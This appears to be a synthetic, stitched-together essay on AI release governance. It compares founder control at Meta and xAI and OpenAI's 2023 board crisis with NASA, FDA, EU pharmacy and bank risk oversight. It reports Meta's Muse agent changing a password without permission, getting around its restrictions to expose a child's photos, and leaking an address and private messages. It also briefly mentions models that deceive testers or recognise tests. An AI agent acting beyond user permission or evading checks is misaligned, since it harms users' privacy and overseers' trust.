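Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April. The Class B shares therefore carry 3.42 billion of 5.62 billion votes, or 61%, although they make up 13% of the stock. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

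Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can elect every director and defeat any proposal that needs a majority. Shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at the company's annual meeting in May 2026, Barchart (2026) reported. One proposal concerned Meta's two classes of shares. Meta doesn't publish votes by class, which makes it harder to see what the other shareholders want. For example, if everyone votes and Zuckerberg opposes a proposal that wins 30% of all votes, it has the support of 30 of the remaining 39 percentage points, or 77% of the other votes.

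The office of chief executive is a separate source of power. A chief executive sets launch dates, appoints the people who review models and largely controls what directors hear. A board can normally remove a chief executive, but Elon Musk's votes protect his position at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. Musk had 85.1% of the votes when SpaceX filed to list its shares in May 2026, according to investingLive (2026). Only holders of Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters. Fund overseers complained in a letter that he could be fired only if he voted against himself, according to Fortune (2026).

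In early 2024, Musk wanted less power than this at Tesla. He asked for about 25% of its votes, which he called "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

### Loyalty and the OpenAI board crisis

Sam Altman held no shares in OpenAI, and the non-profit board that controlled the company could dismiss him. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors did so. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

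Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. By Monday, it had offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

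The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. An outside law firm later reviewed the episode and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the directors had no way to keep the company running without him. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled an organisation with few people left to run it.

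The letter doesn't prove that employees trusted Altman's judgement about safety. Some probably did, but staff also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. The directors had also given employees little reason to take their side. The board might have done better if it had prepared a successor and an explanation it could publish.

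OpenAI's directors weren't trying to stop a particular release, and employees might tolerate a delayed model more readily than the loss of their chief executive. But if a chief executive refuses an order to delay, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, and OpenAI's board had been unable to make a dismissal last.

### Who approves a release at Meta and xAI

Meta updated its risk policy on April 8, 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign a model a risk level based on tests run without safeguards. Meta may release a model at the High or Critical level only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. After staff assess the residual risk, the Chief AI Officer or the director can ask for more testing, require more safeguards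 or approve the model.

The director works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so Wang seems to have the final say on paper. The approval rules state no role for Zuckerberg, but he hired Wang and is his boss. The policy also sends employees' reports of rule-breaking to Wang, the director and an internal governance team, which could discourage complaints about either Wang or the director.

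xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, is less specific. xAI will release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". The company describes the evidence it will consider and says that the final decision reflects an overall judgement, but it doesn't name a person, committee or board that makes that judgement. It does assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. An xAI evaluator who objected to a release couldn't learn from the policy whom she had to persuade.

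### Meta's delay and launch of Muse

Muse is an AI agent, run on Meta's own models, that can send emails, make purchases and use other apps on a person's behalf. Meta had a version it could have released by April 2026, but spent months making it more secure. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes failed to follow commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

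In August, Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss Instinct, a startup with 14 employees whose agent was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg feared losing ground and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on September 8.

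A Meta spokesman denied that pressure from Instinct drove the decision and pointed to the months of delay. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. Yet employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. One described an agent that got around its restrictions and exposed personal photos after someone asked it to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

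Both accounts can be true, because a product can meet a company's minimum standard and still have faults that worry its testers. The evidence that Zuckerberg made the decision is fairly good, but it comes from unnamed people. Infobae's *Mark Zuckerberg ordenó lanzar el asistente de IA de Meta* (2026) attributes the same account to the New York Times, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither report describes a formal recommendation against the launch or explains whether Wang approved it under Meta's framework. That framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Faults like the changed password would fall under a separate review that Meta requires for all new launches.

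Muse had 1.8 million daily users by early October, and journalists had reported only a few incidents. In one, Muse gave a user's address to a seller without permission, and in another it read a user's private messages. The small number of reports is better evidence of safety here than it would be for a rare catastrophe, because with so many users, an agent that often leaked addresses would soon leak many of them. But according to Infobae, Meta hasn't disclosed how many incidents it recorded, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

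### Grok

The clearest evidence of Musk deciding on a Grok release is from 2024. On March 11 he wrote on X that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and six days later the company published the weights of Grok-1. He had sued OpenAI eleven days before his announcement, partly for keeping its technology closed. His public promise is good evidence that he made or at least approved the decision. No internal objection has come to light, and the marginal risk was probably small because weights for models of similar ability were already available. But xAI could not have reversed the release if the risk had turned out to be larger.

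In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tool after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. CNN, citing one unnamed person, reported that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had earlier complained to staff about limits on the tool. The report suggests that Musk opposed stronger safeguards, but it doesn't establish who chose the ones that failed.

### The case for founder authority

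Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company plan for the long term. Meta's board made this argument in its *Proxy Statement* (2026) when it opposed the proposal on share classes. A hired chief executive may leave before the harm from a reckless release appears. Suppose a release has a 2% chance each year of causing a scandal. A chief executive who stays for three years has about a 6% chance of being in office when it happens, while a founder who stays for twenty has about a 33% chance. The founder therefore has more reason to care about the later years.

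Founders are also less exposed to quarterly pressure. Zuckerberg receives a salary of $1 a year and no bonus, and shareholders can't vote him out over a poor quarter. This lets him delay products, and Meta did delay Muse for months while its competitors advanced. But founders still face pressure from rivals. If the account of the August meeting is right, a startup with 14 employees worried Zuckerberg enough to end the delay, despite Meta's value of more than $1.5 trillion.

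Founder control can also make decisions faster. A founder who learns that a model is dangerous can order it off the servers without persuading a committee. He can launch a model just as quickly, but speed matters less there, because launching a day late usually loses some sales, while taking a dangerous model down an hour late may allow an attack. The case for letting a founder act alone is therefore stronger for stopping a release than for starting one.

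The last argument is that everyone knows who is responsible. People at Meta could name the person who declared Muse ready, whereas OpenAI never disclosed who approved GPT-6 Astra. But under Meta's written rules, Wang and the director approve models. If Zuckerberg makes the decision and Wang signs the approval, each can blame the other after a disaster. Meta could avoid this by requiring the person who makes the decision to sign the approval.

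Founder control doesn't by itself determine how carefully a company behaves. Meta and xAI both have dominant founders, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside grading of AI companies, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and gave xAI a failing grade, moving it down from fourth to seventh. A founder's power makes the company depend more on that person's judgement, which can make it more careful or less.

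Zuckerberg has an unusual view of labs holding back AI models. He has called it "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. In an August essay, he also warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, Fortune (2026) reported. That concern is a serious reason to favour wide access, but it also counts against letting one shareholder decide what a company with billions of users releases.

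### Whether a founder can be responsible without being removable

The main objection to founder authority is that someone nobody can remove is responsible in name only. A board's main sanction is dismissal. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect directors who would bring him back. His salary is $1, so they also can't penalize him by cutting it.

Zuckerberg would still face some consequences. If a disaster wiped $100 billion off Meta's value, he would lose about $13 billion. Regulators could fine the company, customers could leave, and talented researchers could resign. Zuckerberg made part of this argument in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said that liability would push companies to be careful and that users would reject agents that didn't do what they wanted.

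So "in name only" is too strong, but these consequences mostly follow harm to the company, not to outsiders. Users have more reason to reject an agent that leaks their own photos than one that helps somebody else attack a hospital.

Shareholder lawsuits may also do little to restrain a founder. TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026) reports that SpaceX's bylaws send most shareholder disputes to arbitration or to a Texas business court that opened in 2024. The law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases there wouldn't be a lawsuit. She said that until a few years ago, Delaware courts had been scrutinizing companies with a controlling shareholder more closely, which partly made up for the founder's extra votes.

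Removal also puts the next decision in someone else's hands, which fines and losses can't do. A founder who loses a lot of money on one reckless launch may learn from it, but if he doesn't, he will still decide whether to release the next model. This seems to me the strongest part of the objection, and pointing to a founder's wealth doesn't answer it.

Suppose Tarn's founder has 61% of the votes. He could promise never to launch a model without Ruiz's agreement, while keeping his own power to delay one. This would preserve much of what is useful about founder control. But he could replace the directors and have the new ones cancel the promise a week before a launch. The promise would bind him only if it gave someone outside his control the power to enforce it.

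### Leaders who are also experts

The choice between experts and executives looks less stark when the executive is also an expert. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Either could read an evaluator's raw results and ask why a test failed, so he would depend less on summaries that leave out detail.

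Hassabis and Amodei have different amounts of power. Hassabis runs a division of Google, whose parent company has its own chief executive and controlling founders. Amodei leads his company, although he shared release decisions with a safety officer under an earlier version of its policy.

The best-known evidence for expert leaders comes from hospitals. In a 2011 study in *Social Science & Medicine*, Amanda Goodall recorded whether a physician or a professional manager ran each hospital in the *U.S. News & World Report* top 100 for cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery. She then compared the magazine's quality scores, which combined death rates, resources such as nursing, and reputation among specialists. Hospitals run by physicians scored about 25% higher.

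Goodall acknowledged that this did not show physicians made better leaders. She compared hospitals at one point in time, so excellent hospitals may have been more likely to hire physicians as leaders, or more attractive to physicians who wanted to lead. A famous doctor at the top might also improve a hospital's reputation, and therefore its score, without improving its care. Because she studied only highly ranked hospitals, the pattern might not hold at ordinary ones. Following the same hospitals before and after they changed leaders would provide stronger evidence, though hospitals also tend to change leaders when something else is changing.

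Even if physicians run hospitals better, the lesson may not apply to AI releases. A physician's training is in patient care, which is much of what the ranking is meant to measure. Building a model has less in common with judging the risk of releasing it. Someone who designed its training may know why it deceives testers, which faults engineers can fix in a week and which tests it could have learned to recognise. But that knowledge is no more useful than an evaluator's for predicting misuse or deciding how much risk is acceptable.

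Builders may also trust their own work too much. Suppose Tarn's founder designed the training that teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests. When Ruiz reports the 6 requests that succeeded, the founder may recognise the cause at once and fix it. But he may also be too confident that the fix will stop tricks she hasn't tried. Her colleagues might hesitate to contradict him, because he knows more about the system than they do and decides their promotions.

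The earlier invented figures illustrate how this deference could do harm. An ordinary executive clears 20% of dangerous models, and an independent expert with a veto reduces that to 4%. Suppose an expert founder clears only 10%. If his staff defer to him so completely that their review adds nothing, Tarn releases 10% of dangerous models, compared with 4% under the ordinary executive and the independent expert. If the founder keeps an equally independent expert who can stop him, the figure falls to 2%.

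## Expert vetoes and expert advice in spaceflight, medicine and banking

In that invented example, the company released the fewest dangerous models when an independent expert could stop its founder. Real experts are rarely so independent, and the people they advise can pressure them, misreport their advice or stop asking for it. All of this has happened in spaceflight, medicine and banking, which have longer records than any AI company.

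### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the events of that evening from testimony.

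The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the first of the two rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold, hard rubber would seal the joint too slowly.

In an early call, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a second call that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disputed the engineers' reasoning and complained that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend launching if Thiokol objected.

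Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and its managers gave it up that night. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. They had some technical grounds. Damaged O-rings had still sealed in tests, and the managers expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. When Kilminster announced the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

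Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove it would fail. They couldn't, because their evidence was inconclusive. Soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not put a number on the danger.

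The engineers were right about the danger, but a better analysis of their own data might have helped him. Nobody on the call compared damage with temperature across all the earlier flights, including those without damage. O-rings in these joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 or so warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 200.

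The people who gave final approval never heard the argument. Late that night, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered the matter resolved at his own level. Aldrich later testified that he had not known Thiokol objected, as did the launch director and the NASA official in overall charge of the launch. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known, but he said this with the benefit of hindsight.

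At 5 a.m., William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, did hear about the dispute. But he also saw a launch recommendation signed by Kilminster, which reassured him. By signing, Kilminster became answerable for the recommendation, but his signature did not show how many engineers disagreed with it.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers whom managers overruled before the Challenger launch, did not ask for an engineers' veto. He testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Thiokol already had a veto, but it did little good because the company wanted to please NASA, its customer. Independence and information mattered more. Thiokol's managers were too dependent on NASA to maintain their objection, and NASA's top officials did not know that Thiokol had objected.

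The lesson about information applies easily to AI. Tarn could require that any recommendation against a launch reach the person who gives final approval, even if its author later withdraws it. This would take minutes and wouldn't require anyone to agree on what makes a model safe.

The engineers' 53°F rule is harder to copy. They couldn't estimate the chance of failure, but they could say that NASA was about to fly outside the conditions it had experience with. The rule would block every frontier model if applied literally, since each new one can do things that earlier ones couldn't. It works better as a limit on how customers use a model. If Ruiz has tested an agent only on tasks of up to an hour, Tarn could limit customers to tasks of that length until she has tested longer ones. Microsoft put a similar limit on Bing's conversations, but only after the launch.

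### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned on February 1, and the seven people aboard died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) wrote that it had "expected to find a vigorous safety organization" at NASA, unlike the "silent safety" system before Challenger. Instead, it found overconfident managers and engineers who put cumbersome regulations ahead of the fundamentals of safety. Warwick, who covered the report for FlightGlobal, wrote that the shuttle programme's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

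In August 2003, the board recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The board also said the authority should have no responsibility "for schedule or program cost", according to NASA's history of the investigation.

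These powers would have addressed specific failures before Challenger. In 1985, NASA put a launch constraint on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without the top officials' knowledge. His project also did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion didn't trigger the reports that Aldrich would have seen. Over time, the commission wrote, NASA and Thiokol came to treat the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk". Someone under no pressure to launch might have refused the second waiver, or at least asked why a third was needed. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, said in Warwick's report that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

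NASA carried out the recommendation in stages. By 2004 it had created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which, according to NASA's implementation plan, was providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. It also made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated power over particular systems to senior engineers outside the shuttle programme. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency moved much of that power to its centres' engineering departments. This brought the people with authority closer to the work, but also to the projects they were supposed to check.

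In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Griffin heard their objections and approved the launch anyway. He accepted a risk to the vehicle, and the two officials did not appeal because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

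One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, but his decision was much better than the one in 1986. The objections reached the person with final authority, he overrode them openly, and everyone knew which risk he had accepted and why the crew would probably survive it. The decision also shows the limit of NASA's reform, which gave technical staff the power to refuse waivers but, at the highest level, still only let them advise on a launch.

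Independence mattered most in the board's proposal. An AI company could copy it by giving power over waivers to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. At Tarn, the product manager who promised customers a Thursday launch shouldn't be able to raise the limit on successful attacks.

But someone can refuse a waiver only if a standard already exists. NASA had decades of engineering standards, while AI companies are still writing theirs. An AI technical authority would often have to write a standard and apply it to a model in the same month. This would give it more discretion than the Columbia board intended, so its independence would matter even more.

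### How often the FDA follows its advisers

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA sometimes consults an advisory committee before deciding. Most members are outside medical and scientific experts, though some represent patients, consumers or industry. They usually vote in public, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

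Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare the vote with the FDA's later action in 298 cases, and the two matched in 262, or 88%. Earlier studies they cite found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often, in 28% of new drug decisions from 1997 to 2006 and 22% of votes from 2008 to 2015. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings and reports agreement in 85%.

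Some of the 88% agreement would occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA usually favour approval. Among the 207 votes on new drugs, 71% were for approval, and the FDA approved 78% of the drugs. If the FDA had ignored the votes and approved drugs at the same rate, its decisions would still have matched them about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The committees' influence can therefore explain at most the difference between 62% and 88%. It may explain less because, as Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may have predicted what the FDA was going to do, or the FDA may have arranged the meetings to favour the decision it wanted.

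The direction of the disagreements depends on when one checks.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted differently after one year | FDA had acted differently by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out 8 votes that a second vote replaced. After one year, the FDA had gone against positive and negative votes at about the same rate. By November 2022, it had approved almost every drug that the advisers supported and a third of those they opposed. Many of the late approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence, so the FDA didn't necessarily overrule its advisers. But it rarely asked the committee to review any new evidence.

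FDA advisers voted to delay approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until results from further trials were available, but the agency approved both without waiting. It has also been stricter than its advisers, asking a company to withdraw two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that the advisers had voted to keep.

The FDA also decides whether to hold a vote. Its drug committees held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. More than half of new drugs went to a committee before approval in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021, according to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite. If the FDA doesn't consult a committee, the committee has no influence on the decision, and no one will count the decision as an override.

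### The approval of aducanumab

In November 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. It later analysed more complete data and said that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. The committee voted on whether the favourable trial could count as primary evidence that the drug was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

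The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, a justification the committee had not voted on. Accelerated approval lets a drug onto the market if it changes something that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited. Three committee members resigned in protest. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who is also an author of the study by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal connection to the question it examines.

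Biogen gained little from the approval. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. A congressional investigation criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would give up aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said the decision was not due to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

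Ending the trial meant nobody learned whether aducanumab works. Supporters of the approval can point to lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid and that modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. In 2023 an FDA committee unanimously endorsed that evidence. The FDA's theory about amyloid may therefore have been partly right. But the advisers had answered the narrower question of whether Biogen's data showed a benefit, and nothing that happened later proved them wrong.

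Independence and public information mattered most in this case. The committee had no veto, and the FDA rejected its advice. But because its members did not work for the FDA and had voted in public, doctors and insurers knew what the agency had rejected. That hurt the FDA's reputation and may have influenced Medicare. An AI company's internal advisers, such as OpenAI's SAG, do not give their advice in public. A company could inform outsiders by publishing an independent panel's recommendation on its most capable models.

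The panel would have a harder job than an FDA committee. Drug advisers usually consider a similar question each time, whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease, and they have clinical trials designed to answer it. Even so, Daval and colleagues found that the wording of the questions varied a lot and could have influenced the votes. There is no agreed trial for AI models, so whoever wrote the panel's question would have even more influence over the answer, and the panel should probably write the question itself.

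### The person who certifies each batch

Companies that make or import medicines in the European Union also need an expert's agreement, but for a much narrower decision, the sale of each batch. Each company must have at least one Qualified Person, who typically has a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years' experience. The company can't sell a batch until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the medicine's approval. The authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

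Qualified Persons have a power that the FDA's advisers lack, even though they may be employees of the company. But regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its side effects, so the Qualified Person has to establish only whether each batch matches the approved product.

The binding certificate and the personal duty behind it both work because the question is precise. If a batch contains the wrong dose, a sales director can't plausibly argue that the Qualified Person has misunderstood the company's strategy, and a Qualified Person who signs anyway has no plausible way to shift the blame to the sales director.

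A batch of tablets can be checked against an approved specification, but each frontier model is a new product with no such specification. Anyone who certified a model as "safe" would therefore be accepting a risk on everyone's behalf while appearing only to check the model. Some parts of a launch do repeat, however, and Ruiz could certify that customers will receive the version she tested, that the staff completed every required test, and that the safeguards are switched on. Tarn could make her certificate compulsory without giving her any say over how much risk to accept.

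Such a certificate could have stopped Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, if the company had required a record of that approval. It would not have prevented the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and so no result to certify.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks face a problem more like the one AI companies face. A trader can earn steady profits from a bet that occasionally loses a fortune, and collect several bonuses before it does. Banks employ risk managers to stop this, but a bank can appoint a risk manager to satisfy its regulators and then ignore that person's advice.

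Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2013, tested whether stronger risk management made a difference. They studied 72 of the largest publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts about the company:

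- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among its five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six facts into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures how the facts vary together. They compared each year's index with the next year's tail risk, meaning a company's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days. Across the sample, that loss averaged 4.7% a day.

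A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. Reductions of that size would bring the average loss down from 4.7% a day to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The effect is modest, but an ordinary organisational change seldom has a large effect on a bank's worst days. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

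The larger of the two estimates comes from comparing each company with itself in other years. That removes permanent differences between companies, such as a cautious culture, but a company may become more cautious and strengthen its risk management at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think that this does happen and is very hard to separate from the effect of risk management. Their further statistical tests suggested that it could not explain the whole result. However, the companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that a company's lasting appetite for risk influences both its losses and its risk management.

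A later change in the law allowed a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had them. It found that requiring a risk committee made no difference to risk, and it found weak evidence that requiring a chief risk officer increased it.

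They also tried comparing banks just above and just below each size threshold, and again found no effect. But there were too few banks near $50 billion to run this test for chief risk officers, as Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in their summary. The evidence on risk committees is therefore stronger than the evidence on risk officers. Other provisions of Dodd-Frank could also have hidden a small effect.

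A third study found that chief risk officers could make things worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, Pernell and a colleague, 2017) reported that banks which appointed them went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives. One explanation is that the officers wanted to maximise profit for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to do that. Another is that other managers felt free to take more risk once someone else was in charge of preventing it.

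These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior, well paid and closely supervised a bank's risk management was, while Dodd-Frank mostly required the positions to exist. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a committee or an officer. A bank that dislikes the rule can comply by appointing a junior officer with little influence. If risk management does reduce risk, the most likely reasons are the officer's independence and standing, though the evidence for this is only a correlation.

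Tarn could copy this standing fairly easily. It could make its head of safety one of its five highest-paid executives, paid in salary instead of shares, and put someone who has run model evaluations on a board committee that meets every month. It would be much harder to measure whether this works than it is in banking, where daily share prices reflect how badly a bank is doing.

Bank risk officers and heads of AI safety also protect different people. A bank's tail risk, as these studies measure it, is the risk to its shareholders. A chief risk officer who reduces it protects the bank from its own risk-taking, which gives the chief executive some reason to be grateful. Many of the people an AI company's head of safety protects are outside the company, so the head of safety can't count on the same gratitude from the chief executive.

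### What vetoes cost

Critics of the FDA complain that its caution keeps useful drugs from patients. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, an extra 626 days of waiting would lead to about 1,700 preventable deaths. This figure overstates the harm done by expert advice, because the drugs that committees voted against often had weaker evidence, and some companies used the time to improve it. The FDA might have delayed many of these drugs without any vote.

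A strict rule can also cause more delay than its proponents expect. Mulloy thought that a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April, whereas Thiokol's first suggestion, to wait until the afternoon, would have delayed the launch by only a few hours. Engineers who have a veto should therefore explain their concerns and say what would resolve them.

Fear of blame can make experts too cautious. Suppose Ruiz has a veto and considers only her own interests. If a disaster from a model she had cleared would hurt her 100 times as much as a needless delay, she will block any release with more than about a 1% chance of disaster (1/101). If personal legal liability raised that ratio to 1,000, she would block anything above about 0.1%. That is a twentieth of the 2% cutoff in the earlier worked example, where the chief executive's own cutoff was ten times too high.

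Decision-makers also avoid blame, sometimes by not asking for advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals, to protect its reputation. Counts of meetings can't establish that motive, and Daval and colleagues also mention the resources needed to prepare for meetings and the disruption of the pandemic. But the incentive exists, and Tarn's chief executive would have the same one if he could choose when to consult Ruiz.

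Tarn could reduce these drawbacks by requiring Ruiz to review every major launch and, if she blocks one, to state what evidence would change her mind. The FDA's committees have occasionally worked this way. Between 2010 and 2021, they voted a second time on eight drugs. They had opposed six of them the first time but supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved all eight.

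## Licensed engineers and the duty to put public safety first

Tarn can take away any power it might give Ruiz. A licensed engineer's veto over structural plans, however, comes from the state, and only the state can withdraw it. In the United States, a builder generally can't get a permit for a bridge or a large building until a licensed engineer has put a seal on the plans. The company can dismiss an engineer who refuses, but its managers can't seal the plans themselves, and any engineer who takes over faces the same penalties for approving a bad design.

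### How an engineer earns and loses a licence

Each state issues its own licences, and qualifying usually takes about eight years. A candidate earns an accredited engineering degree, passes the general Fundamentals of Engineering exam, works for about four years under licensed engineers, and passes a second exam in one discipline, such as civil or chemical engineering. A state board then checks the record and grants the title of Professional Engineer. A member of the Texas board's advisory committee recalled in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Texas has reserved the word "engineer" for licence holders since 1937. That year, a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children.

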